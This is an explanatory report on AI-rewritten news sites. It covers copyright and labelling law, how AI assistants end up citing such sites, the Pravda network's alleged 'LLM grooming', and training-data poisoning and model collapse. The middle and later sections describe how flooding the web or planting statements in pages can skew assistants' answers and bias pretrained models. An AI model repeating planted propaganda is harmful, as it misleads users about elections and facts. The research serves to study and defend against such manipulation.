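Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive gives European publishers a further right to control, for about two years, how online services reproduce their publications. The right does not cover links, very short extracts or bare facts. Apig (2026), the French newspaper publishers' association, welcomed the EU Court of Justice's ruling of 12 May 2026 on this right. It says the court confirmed that publishers can claim fair payment when they authorise this use of their publications, and that the right applies to every online service.

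The right might also cover machine paraphrases. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, concluded that answers from chatbots such as Google's Gemini can infringe the right, Boero reported in November (*Un chatbot a-t-il le droit de résumer un article de presse ?*, 2026). The judges don't have to follow this opinion, but if they do, publishers will have a better argument against websites whose rewrites stay close to the original.

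So far, European politicians have mostly used this right against large platforms. On 19 November 2026 the French parliament adopted a law to make Google and Meta pay for press content (Blick, *La France adopte une loi pour que Google et Meta paient*, 2026). Arcom, the French media regulator, will be able to demand data, impose penalties and set the payment (Boero, *Droits voisins*, 2026). These powers are useful against a company that has refused to negotiate, but less useful against an anonymous copier who has no intention of negotiating.

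French publishers found a way to act against one such copier, News.dayFR. The site had operated since 2021 and republished up to 6,000 articles a day, according to TorrentFreak's *AI-Powered News Piracy Site Blocked By ISPs After Court Sides With Publishers*. The publishers could not identify its owner, so on 11 February 2025 a coalition of about 40 outlets began proceedings against France's main internet providers. French copyright law lets a court order measures against anyone who could help stop an infringement, even if they did not commit it.

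The Paris Judicial Court ruled for the publishers on 7 May 2025. According to *Judicial Blocking of the "news.dayfr.com" Website* (2025), an analysis by the French law firm DDG, the court found infringement "notwithstanding the slight modifications made to the reproduced articles". It ordered Bouygues Télécom, Free, Orange, SFR and SFR Fibre to block the site within 15 days of receiving the judgment, keep it blocked for 18 months and pay the cost themselves. Free had asked for the block to last no more than 12 months.

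The owner's secrecy helped the publishers' case. News.dayFR lacked the legal notice that French law requires, and its registration did not reveal who held the address. The court took this as evidence that the people behind the site knew almost everything on it was unlawful.

The judgment concerns near-copies and doesn't mention AI. A publisher could therefore cite it against a site that republishes articles with a few words changed, but it would carry much less weight against one that writes new articles from the same facts.

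The order had practical limits too. The case took 85 days, long enough for the site to publish about half a million articles at its top rate. TorrentFreak found that the articles the publishers had listed were gone, but a new address, euro.dayfr.com, was online. The court had named the whole dayfr.com domain, so providers could block that address as well, but the owner could still register a different domain. Many other sites used the same publishing software.

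DDG published its analysis a week after the judgment, too soon to rule out an appeal. An appeal seems unlikely, since Orange had not opposed the block and the other providers' recorded objections mainly concerned its scope and length. If the providers began blocking in late May or early June 2025, the 18-month block ends in late November or early December 2026, unless the publishers have obtained an extension.

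### When AI-written news needs a label

Labelling laws cover rewrites that copyright law would allow. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires professional users of AI to label text that a model wrote or altered if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists politics, public services, health and scientific or cultural developments open to public debate among these matters. A report on the pool closure would need a label, while an ordinary recipe probably would not.

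The Act exempts text that has gone through human review or editorial control, if a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for it. According to the Commission, a reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the article, so checking the spelling is not enough. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out that the text loses the exemption if AI materially changes it after an editor has approved it.

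Unlike NewsGuard's analysts, a regulator can ask the publisher for evidence of the review. An owner who claims that one person reviews 53 articles a day would need to explain how that person does it.

The EU AI Act's duty to label began on 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, but they did not delay the duty for publishers. Only companies that supply AI systems already on the market got more time, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). They had until 2 December to add marks that software can detect. Publishers don't have to label anything they generated before 2 August, so an owner can leave thousands of older articles unlabelled.

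The label must be clear when a reader first sees the text. *« Sites d'actu » générés par IA*, by the French media watchdog Acrimed, quotes a local site's legal notice, which says that a program writes the articles and nobody reads them before publication. Few readers open a legal notice, so this would probably not be enough unless the articles are also labelled. Le Fil IA puts a similar statement on the article page, along with a link to the original report and a note that a second model checked the sources.

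Labelling text as AI-written is no defence against a copyright claim. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) state that publishers of AI-written text must still respect other people's intellectual property. The label could even help a publisher who brings a claim, because it confirms that a program produced the text.

The Act can apply to owners outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will use their content, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). It would cover a site in Morocco that writes in French for readers in France. National authorities do most of the enforcing, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but an authority can't collect a fine without knowing whom to fine. Hosting companies have no duty to label content, although the Commission encourages them to preserve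 labels.

By 31 July, about 190 organisations had signed the voluntary code that accompanies the EU's transparency rules, according to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*. Site owners who hide their identity from readers are unlikely to sign it.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, give platforms more of the work. AI services must add visible labels and hidden data to what they generate, and people who post AI-written material must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden data and warn readers when they find it or otherwise suspect AI use. This makes anonymous accounts on Chinese platforms easier to deal with, but a site outside China that publishes for foreign readers can ignore the rules.

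US federal law imposes no general duty to label AI-written news. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. In early 2026, New York legislators introduced the NY FAIR News Act, which would require news organisations to label content substantially written by AI and to have a person review it before publication. The bill lapses at the end of 2026 unless it has become law by then. A law like this would also face First Amendment objections, since the government would be telling publishers what to print.

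### Acting against an owner nobody can name

| Rule | Who can enforce it | Use against an anonymous owner abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The publisher or author | Good for removing close copies, poor for recovering money |
| Hot news | A competing US news publisher | Very little without a named defendant |
| EU press publishers' right | The publisher | Some, through court orders against other companies |
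| EU labelling duty | National authorities | Little unless they can identify the owner |
| China's labelling measures | Chinese authorities | Useful on Chinese platforms only |

A publisher's cheapest option is to send a takedown notice to the site's host. Under US law, a host that promptly removes infringing material keeps its protection from damages. The site's owner can object, but only by giving a name and address, which most anonymous owners will want to avoid. After sending a notice, the publisher can also ask a US court for a subpoena that requires the host to identify the customer.

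Takedown notices work badly against large numbers of copied pages, because each notice has to identify the copied material and a program can publish more pages the same day. Hosts in other countries may ignore the notices. A publisher also can't honestly send one for a rewrite that takes only the facts from its article.

Advertising companies are a more promising source of owners' names, since they have to pay somebody. An order requiring Google to identify the holder of one AdSense account could expose the owner of every site that uses it. Making the advertising company itself pay damages is much harder. In Perfect 10 v. Visa (2007), a US appeals court held that card companies were not liable for processing payments to websites that sold copied photographs.

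For sites that depend on search traffic, a delisting order would probably do more damage than blocking by internet providers, because it removes the source of their readers wherever the owner or host is. French courts have ordered delisting in other kinds of piracy case. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes two decisions of December 2023 that, at the request of the broadcaster Canal Plus, required Google and Microsoft to delist sites showing sports matches illegally. In July 2026 the Paris court issued 14 more orders, according to a TorrentFreak article reposted on macaw.me. Some required Google and Bing to remove sites from their French results, and others required VPNs and public DNS services, which people can use to get around a provider's block, to block access too.

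Apig, which represents newspaper publishers, is also seeking to have search engines delist "mirror sites" that pirate its members' content, starting with the platform Bookys, according to La Lettre's *La plateforme Bookys dans le viseur des éditeurs de quotidiens* (2026). The sports cases are an imperfect model because they rely on a law written for live broadcasts, but the copyright provision used against News.dayFR is broad enough to cover search engines.

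Google can act much faster on its own. It removed nine French sites from Discover in one night, while the publishers needed almost three months to get one site blocked. There are thousands of AI-run sites in French alone, so suing over them one by one is impractical. Court orders are still useful against the largest copiers, because Google has to obey a judge but can change its own policy at any time. However, the publisher must first prove infringement, so an owner who tells the model to use only the facts may avoid both the notice and the order.

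## How AI assistants come to cite these sites

A rewritten article can also influence people who never open it. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity search the web, process some of the pages they find, and write an answer with links to its sources. Many users will read only the answer, so they depend on the software to choose good sources.

### From the question to the citation

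Suppose someone asks an assistant when Millbrook's swimming pool will close. The companies don't publish every detail, but the process generally works like this:

1. A language model turns the question into one or more search queries, such as "Millbrook pool closure date".
2. A search engine finds matching pages and ranks them, much as it would for an ordinary search.
3. The assistant's software fetches some of the pages and selects the passages that seem most relevant.
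4. The model uses those passages to write an answer, for example that the pool will close in June.
5. The software adds links to the pages that are supposed to support the answer.

An AI-run news site can enter at the second step if one of its pages closely matches the query. Its operators can easily arrange this by having a program publish a page for every likely question.

The third step may then exclude the original report if the local paper has a paywall or blocks AI companies' software from its site. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research showing that reputable news sites block this software more often than sites that carry misinformation. If the local paper blocks it and the site that copied the report does not, the copy may be the only version the assistant can use.

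At the fourth step, the model has a few passages of text and little evidence of who did the reporting. A fluent rewrite contains the same facts as the original, often in equally confident language.

Several rewrites of one report can also look like independent confirmation. If three reporters checked the closing date separately, and each had a 10% chance of getting it wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. But if two of the sites had rewritten the third site's report, all three would depend on one reporter's phone call. The chance would still be 10%, so an answer with three links would be 100 times as likely to be wrong as it appeared.

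Propagandists can create this effect deliberately. Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, describes how stories from Storm-1516, the pro-Russian operation that imitates local newspapers, spread across so many fringe sites that they eventually appear in search results. AI systems that summarise those pages then reinforce the false stories.

### How many cited pages are AI-written

Allaham and Diakopoulos measured how often assistants cite AI-written pages by asking ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions in English. The questions covered politics (175), health (257) and the environment (280). They used the assistants' websites, as ordinary users do, because answers from an API can differ.

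The questions came from real people. Those on politics and health came from a collection of queries to AI search tools in spring 2025, and those on the environment came from a climate chatbot whose users were mostly in France. The researchers left out questions specifically about countries other than the United States.

The four assistants gave 2,848 answers, and 91.2% of them included citations. The citations linked to 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 pages and ran it through Pangram's detector, which rated 3,056 of those, about 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-written.

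| Assistant | Pages cited per question | Flagged, all topics | Flagged, health | Flagged, environment | Flagged, politics | Flagged pages per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8.4 | 27.8% | 31.6% | 25.8% | 22.2% | 2.3 |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 14.7% | 18.1% | 13.4% | 8.6% | 1.1 |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 9.4% | 12.0% | 8.6% | 5.1% | 0.7 |
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 7.3% | 6.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% | 1.1 |

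The shares for all topics are from the paper, and the other flagged figures are calculated from its counts. The shares for each topic are probably too low, because the denominator is every page the assistant cited, including pages whose text the researchers could not extract. The overall figure for ChatGPT is probably too low for the same reason. If the researchers extracted text from 73% of ChatGPT's sources, the same rate as for the whole sample, its share would be about 10%.

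Flagged pages made up a much smaller share of ChatGPT's citations than of Gemini's, but ChatGPT cited twice as many pages, so users of either would encounter about the same number of flagged pages per question. Copilot did worst on all three topics.

Across the four assistants, 16.3% of the pages cited in answers about health were flagged, compared with 13.3% for the environment and 11% for politics. The environment had the most flagged pages, 1,633, because answers on that subject cited more pages. Politics is the closest of the three subjects to news, and every assistant had its lowest share of flagged pages there.

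The true shares could be considerably higher, because Pangram's detector may miss some AI-written articles. In a laboratory test, it classified 200 human texts and 200 AI texts without a mistake. But Allaham and Diakopoulos also tried it on 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, and it labelled only 72 as AI. If a model wrote all 105, the detector missed 31.4%. Correcting for that miss rate, and assuming no false alarms, raises the 16% to about 23%. The seven sites covered news, entertainment, lifestyle and technology, so the detector may miss a different proportion of pages about health or climate.

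A flagged page may still be accurate, and most of the flagged pages that the paper lists by site were not news. They included 61 Reddit pages, 15 Wikipedia pages and 44 pages from PMC, the US government's archive of medical research. The PMC pages might include a sound paper by a scientist who used a chatbot to polish the English. The Times of India, an established newspaper, had 35 flagged pages out of 78. The researchers didn't check whether the flagged pages were accurate or whether any errors got into the assistants' answers.

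Many of the other flagged pages came from little-known sites about health or the environment. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations but accounted for only 2.9% of the flagged pages. Of the sites in the sample, 59.1% were cited just once. This makes quality control difficult, because a company could quickly review the 25 most-cited sites but would still have thousands of others to check.

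The paper's list also understates how much some owners contribute, because it counts sections of the same site separately. Five entries, covering climate, pollution, lifestyle, energy and news, are all sections of sustainability-directory.com. Together they had 99 flagged pages, more than any other site on the list. The top entry, iere.org, had 62.

### Fake local papers and the 2026 House races

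NPR, the American public broadcaster, ran the test closest to local news. Its October 2026 report described a group of 37 sites that boosted Democratic candidates while posing as local news outlets. Nobody has publicly established who runs them. NPR asked AI products about competitive races for the US House of Representatives, and ChatGPT cited sites posing as local news in 19 responses, about half of those tested. Google's products avoided promoting such sites.

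Half of the responses is a striking share, but it amounts to only 19 responses. If NPR tested about 38 responses and each was independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

The 19 responses are evidence that ChatGPT can mistake a political site for a local newspaper. They don't belong in the count of AI-written sources, because people may have written the articles.

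House races are a good opportunity for such sites because many questions about these races are data voids, meaning that few reliable pages exist and poor ones are easy to find. Hundreds of outlets cover a presidential candidate's views on taxes, but a question about a House candidate's record on a local hospital may match only a few pages. A site with the district's name in its title and an article about each candidate would be a close match.

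The difference between ChatGPT and Google's products suggests that an assistant's maker can prevent it from citing these sites even when there is little reliable coverage. But Gemini cited flagged pages at a higher rate than ChatGPT in the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, so the difference does not show that Google is better at choosing sources in general.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

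Researchers disagree about whether propagandists publish pages specifically for AI assistants to find. The debate centres on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian sites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, putting out more than 3.6 million articles a year. That is about 66 per site every day. The network mostly copies and translates articles rather than rewriting them, but its pages reach assistants in the same way as those of an AI-run news site.

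The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed intended to influence chatbots rather than people. Critics call this "LLM grooming," which means flooding the web with false claims so that language models pick them up, either in a search or during training. The network's low readership fits this explanation. The Decoder cites an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

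In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test the following month and found a rate of 5%. They attribute the chatbots' links to Pravda sites to data voids, which are topics with few reliable sources.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
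|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok) |
| Questions | 15 false stories, with three prompts for each | 13 prompts, each put to every chatbot eight times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33.5% | 5% (21 answers) |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% (56 answers) | 8% (34 answers) |

The two tests' results are much closer for links to Pravda sites than for repeated false claims. Riddle Russia, a publication on Russian politics, reports that 56 answers in NewsGuard's test linked to Pravda sites. Since about 151 of the 450 answers (33.5%) repeated a false claim, at least 95 of those had no such link. The chatbots may have picked up these claims from other websites or from their training data, so the 33.5% does not measure how often they relied on the network.

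Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers. They also say that the prompts were obscure and designed to get past safety filters, and that NewsGuard confused answers that repeated false claims with answers that identified them as disinformation. According to The Decoder, however, NewsGuard did categorise these separately, with 48.2% of answers debunking the claim and 18.2% inconclusive. Without the full set of answers, outsiders cannot tell how many NewsGuard misclassified.

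The best evidence for data voids is that the number of links to Pravda sites varied with the kind of question. Alyukov and colleagues used three prompts about well-known false claims that reputable outlets had debunked, and none of the 96 answers linked to a Pravda site. Five prompts from NewsGuard led to 14 links in 160 answers. Another five prompts were about details found only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia, and led to 20 links in 160 answers.

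One would expect this pattern if assistants turn to poor sources when they have no good ones. But the comparison uses 416 answers to only 13 questions, three broad and ten narrow, and different questions could have changed the result.

Of the 34 answers that linked to a Pravda site, only four used the link to support a falsehood. Copilot supplied nearly all the links, while Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims. Counting only these links would therefore have made Gemini look far more reliable than it was.

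Data voids explain why an assistant finds a Pravda page, but not why somebody published it. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, while Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered it. Pravda's volume weakens that argument, because an operator who can publish 3.6 million articles a year will fill some voids without knowing where they are.

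The large number of unread pages doesn't prove that the operation intended to influence chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and millions of articles would look impressive in a report to funders. Only evidence from inside the operation, such as instructions to staff, could establish the motive.

Later tests have not resolved the disagreement. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine, written in five languages. The study was done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. Nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets, including some that the EU has banned, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian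 propaganda sources*.

That rate is higher than the 8% in Alyukov and colleagues' test, but it covers state-controlled outlets in general rather than one network of copying sites. Some of the references may also have been reasonable. An answer about Russia's position in peace talks might need to cite a Russian official's statement, though it should make clear who controls the outlet that published it.

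In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) retried some of NewsGuard's prompts. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims, including one that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, and linked to fact-checkers. The writer called the test anecdotal. The results could reflect better software, but fact-checkers had also had months to publish articles that filled the gaps in coverage of those claims.

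### What the assistants' makers can do

An assistant could check each site against a list of known disinformation sites before using its pages. This check would work well against a network whose addresses are already public. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, 30 answers linked to a Pravda site without supporting a false claim. Only one of them explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one side of conflicting reports, which a list of 150 addresses could have prevented.

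Such a list, like advertisers' exclusion lists, works less well against small sites that nobody has found yet. Allaham and Diakopoulos found flagged pages on 1,754 sites, and two thirds of those sites had only one flagged page.

Software could check who owns a site by looking for a named owner and for advertising accounts or other details that connect it with other sites. It could then treat the five sections of sustainability-directory.com, for example, as one source. This would also help with fake local papers, since a newspaper that names neither its owner nor its editor is a poor source of information about an election.

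No published test has measured how much ownership checks would improve an assistant's answers. The DeGenTWeb study suggests that many sites would be hard to link by owner, since most of the AI-written sites with an AdSense account did not share it with another site.

To avoid false confirmation, an assistant would have to recognise when several pages come from one report and count them as one source. NewsGuard's test of Grammarly showed that comparing the wording isn't enough. The assistant would need to compare facts, quotations and publication times, as investigators do, and then cite the earliest report or the one with the original reporting.

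Researchers could test this with 100 stories that each contain a known error and have several known copies. They would ask an assistant about each error with grouping switched on and off, and count how often it presented the false detail as confirmed. They should also include stories that several newsrooms reported separately, because grouping those would discard real confirmation.

When an assistant finds only weak sources, it could warn the user or decline to answer. Gemini gave safety warnings in the Maristany de las Casas audit. Search engines already show warning banners for data voids, but inconsistently. Alyukov and colleagues recommend such banners and suggest passing the warnings on to chatbots. They also want search companies to work with news organisations to publish reliable material on subjects that lack it.

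Declining to answer would prevent some false answers, but it would also make assistants less useful where there is little local news. If one small paper has reported the pool closure, the assistant finds a single page on an obscure site, just as it would if the story were invented. A better answer would give the June date, say that only one outlet has reported it, and link to the council's agenda so the user can check.

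## What the articles do to AI training data

Soon after an AI-run news site goes offline, assistants can no longer cite its articles. But if a developer has already trained a model on them, the effects last until the developer trains a new model.

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a short piece of text, across a huge collection of writing. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. That is far too many for people to read beforehand, so developers use programs to select the web pages a model learns from.

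### From a web page to a training set

A rewritten report on the closure of Millbrook's swimming pool would typically go through these steps, though the order varies:

1. A crawler, which is a program that follows links and saves what it finds, downloads the page.
2. An extraction program takes out the article's text and leaves behind the menus and footers.
3. Filters discard pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or unlike good prose.
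4. Another program looks for duplicates and keeps one copy of each.
5. The developer mixes the remaining pages with other material, such as books and computer code, and decides how much of each to use.

Many developers start from Common Crawl's archive of web pages instead of crawling the web themselves. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the archive supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open training collection. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. Two other public collections, DCLM and FineWeb, come entirely from Common Crawl. The largest AI companies don't publish what their training data contains, so these open collections are the best guide to how the process works.

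Graf and colleagues tested whether text that outsiders plant on web pages could enter training data. They added planted text to archived copies of pages, so that no real site was affected, and ran the copies through Dolma 3's filters. Of every 1,000 pages whose planted text survived extraction, 288 passed the rule-based checks, 116 also passed the English-language checks, and 55 passed the final quality filter. With the original text, 72 would have passed, so the planted text made little difference. They also found that programmatic adverts hardly ever reach the extracted text. An AI-run news site's articles can therefore enter the training data, mostly without the adverts that pay for the site.

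The filters discard most pages based on how the text looks, without checking whether it is accurate. The quality filter from the original Dolma collection removes lines that don't end in punctuation. It then rejects pages with heavy repetition, too few common English words, or too many lines that start with bullet points. A rewritten news story has full sentences, ordinary vocabulary and neat paragraphs, so it passes all of these checks.

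The DeGenTWeb study provides some evidence of this. He and Govindan chose which pages to examine using Dolma's filter, which was designed for training data, so every site they classed as mostly AI-written had at least 15 pages that passed it. About a fifth of the newest sites in their sample were in that class. The filter clearly lets AI writing through, but the study doesn't show whether AI-written pages pass more often than human ones, and some developers add stricter filters.

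Older spinning programs were easier to deal with, since a quality filter may notice their odd word combinations. Fluent rewriting removes that clue.

### Why duplicate removal misses a rewrite

Programs that look for near-duplicates usually compare short sequences of words. Here are two invented sentences:

> The council voted to close the pool in June.

> Councillors have decided to shut the pool in June.

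Each contains seven sequences of three consecutive words. They share two, "the pool in" and "pool in June", which leaves 12 distinct sequences in all. The usual score is:

**overlap = shared sequences / all distinct sequences**

For these sentences it is 2/12, or about 0.17. With sequences of five words, which make a stricter test, the score would be zero.

If somebody copies a 600-word article and changes one word in the middle, each version has 598 three-word sequences, and only three of them differ. The overlap is 595/601, or 0.99, so a program that removes pages scoring above 0.8 would catch the copy. But if a model reworded the whole article as thoroughly as the sentence about the pool, the score would stay near 0.17 and both versions would remain in the training set.

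A developer cannot compare every pair of pages directly, since a billion pages form about 500 quadrillion pairs. Instead, programs reduce each page to a short fingerprint and use the fingerprints to estimate how much pages overlap. This is faster but has the same weakness as direct comparison, because the fingerprint still depends on the exact words.

Developers could compare meanings instead, by using a model to turn each page into a list of numbers and looking for pages whose numbers are close together. That would catch many rewrites, but it could also delete a second reporter's independent account of the same council meeting. Telling the two apart would require information about who did the reporting, which AI-run news sites remove.

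Even when duplicate removal works, it may delete the original and keep a copy. Comparing two nearly identical pages doesn't show which came first, and the date on a copied page can be wrong.

### False facts and repeated reports

A model can learn a false statement from a rewritten article, for example that the pool will close in July. Graf and colleagues' experiment is the closest test of how easily this happens. They trained small models from scratch on ordinary web text, adding statements that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. These statements made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the training data. The trained models assigned a higher probability to statements that favoured the chosen company than to the same statements with the names swapped.

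Training the models further as chat assistants, with no planted text, weakened the effect. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of it, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The effect could be smaller still in commercial models, which are hundreds or thousands of times larger, but a trend from such small models isn't reliable evidence of that.

The experiment is better evidence about widely copied falsehoods than about single mistakes, because the planted statements all pushed in one direction and appeared many times. A wrong date on two obscure pages may not affect a model. The hoax about Netanyahu's psychiatrist, which several sites repeated, is closer to what the experiment tested.

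Some developers now use a model to rewrite web pages before training on them. This produces cleaner text but leaves most false claims in place, because the model is supposed to preserve the meaning. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed most planted nonsense and odd instructions but kept about two thirds of the planted claims.

A different harm arises when one report, accurate or not, is counted many times. Suppose one reporter writes that the pool will close in June and another, who spoke to a different official, writes July. A training set with both articles mentions each date once. If nine sites rewrite the first article and duplicate removal misses all nine versions, the set has ten mentions of June and one of July. If the nine sites had copied the article word for word, duplicate removal would have deleted their copies and left one mention of each date. Rewriting therefore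 gives a report more influence on training than exact copying does.

A user of an AI search assistant can open the links and notice that they lead to the same story, but has no links to open when a model answers from its training data.

The remaining harm is a loss of variety. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages resemble one another more than human-written pages do. If AI-written pages make up a growing share of training data, unusual facts, words and opinions could become rarer in each new model. The extreme form of this loss is called model collapse.

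### How model collapse works

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses rare material. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

Models trained on other models' output lose rare information mainly because every training set is a limited sample. If one in 1,000 texts mentions a particular village and the next model learns from 500 texts, there is a 61% chance that none of them mentions it. A model trained only on those texts cannot learn about the village, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

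A bell curve makes the process easier to calculate. For example, suppose a model learns only how long news articles are. It receives M lengths, calculates their average and variance (a measure of how spread out they are), and generates M new lengths from the bell curve with those values. The next model learns only from the new lengths, and so on.

The standard method, maximum likelihood, estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is slightly too small on average. The factor is 1 − 1/M, which gives:

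**expected variance after n generations = original variance × (1 − 1/M)ⁿ**

With 100 samples per generation (M = 100), each generation loses 1% of the remaining variance on average. After 100 generations, about 37% of the original variance is left (0.99¹⁰⁰). With a million samples per generation, 99.99% would remain.

Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance eventually falls to zero with probability 1, even when statisticians correct the bias in the formula by dividing by M − 1 instead of M. With this correction, the expected variance never changes, because it is an average that includes a few chains whose variance has grown enormously, while nearly all the others have shrunk.

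Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of generations before a model collapses grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. By their formula for a simple model that draws words at random, a word that appeared 30 times in the original data has more than a 99% chance of surviving ten generations, while a word that appeared three times has about a 40% chance. Models might therefore lose a local subject, such as a swimming pool that only one newspaper wrote about, even though national politics would survive many generations.

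Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, OPT-125m, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with text about church architecture that muddled some dates. The next generation wrote about St Peter's Basilica in Rome and another in Buenos Aires. By the fifth generation, the text was about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

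When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly. They also generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most likely wording and so reduces variety by itself. Website owners mostly use chatbots that choose words more randomly.

### What changes when the old data stay

The bell-curve example assumes that developers throw away all their old data before training each new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it.

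They used a linear model, which predicts one number from a weighted sum of others. Each generation learns from numbers that the previous one produced, with some random noise added. If new data replace old, the expected error grows in proportion to the number of generations, n. If data accumulate, it is:

**error = first model's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)**

By the nth generation, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise adds to the squared error in proportion to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

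| Generation | Error if new data replace old | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | 1.64 |

Tests on small language models trained on short stories for young children gave similar results. Error rose over the generations when new model-written stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Error still rose, though more slowly, when the researchers used an equally large dataset made up entirely of new output, so the larger amount of data did not explain the difference.

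GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in this test, so the test did not measure the value of human writing. In a related experiment with pictures of faces, even with accumulation, the models kept broad features but stopped producing details such as glasses.

Other researchers are more pessimistic. According to a survey in *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved in *Strong model collapse* (2024) that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. Much of the dispute is about definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues read 28 papers for *Position* (2025) and found eight meanings of "model collapse". In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' linear model, the error can end up 64% higher than at the start, which is collapse if any increase counts, but not if the error has to grow without limit.

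Schaeffer and colleagues argue that accumulation is much closer to how the web works, since existing text stays online after a model is trained. They don't expect AI text on the web to make models fail catastrophically, but they do expect models to lose some rare material, and say it is unclear how much or how quickly. Schaeffer and one co-author, Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation paper, so they are partly endorsing their own earlier work. Still, the assumption that developers discard all human writing is plainly wrong, and their conclusion doesn't depend on the linear model alone.

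The web differs from both models in other ways. People keep adding new writing, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites research in which adding fresh real data in each round prevented collapse. AI text on the web also comes from many language models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that this diversity helps, although Dolezal and colleagues say it is an open question whether the damage persists across a mixture of models. Developers may also train on only part of the accumulated text. Schaeffer and colleagues say the error seems to level off in that case too, but nobody has proved that it must.

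Old human writing in the training data helps preserve a model's grammar, general knowledge and account of past events, but it helps least with news because it contains nothing about, for example, a council vote last week. The only text about a new local story may be one report and several rewrites, and adding 20 years of older newspapers does not change that proportion.

### Where the AI text is

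Developers can reduce the share of AI text in their training data by choosing which parts of the web to use. Visokay and colleagues divided the domains in Common Crawl into six tiers by PageRank. This score is based on links from other domains, and links from well-linked domains count for more.

| | Most-linked tier | Least-linked tier |
|---|---|---|
| Typical sites | WordPress.org, the Internet Archive, the European Union | Small businesses, local organisations, personal sites |
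| Pages with AI text, August 2026 | 11.6% | 27.5% |
| After adjusting for language, page length and type of address | 11.1% | 26.7% |

The adjustment hardly changes the gap, so the gap does not exist merely because the least-linked sites have more pages in English or on .com addresses.

The two lowest tiers contain 99% of all domains and 70.5% of the pages the researchers could assess. They account for about 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021. National news outlets are mostly in the middle tiers, along with universities and government bodies.

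A developer who favours well-linked domains would therefore take in less AI text, though still a substantial amount. This would probably exclude a site like Buckeye State Press, which had a new address and few links. It would be unlikely to exclude Space Daily, which had earned links over 30 years and kept them when Brown Brothers Media bought it. An owner who revives an abandoned address also inherits its links. A new local paper with two real reporters would rank near the bottom at first because few sites would link to it.

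Like the other page surveys, this one doesn't show how many of the pages are news.

### When newspapers block the crawlers

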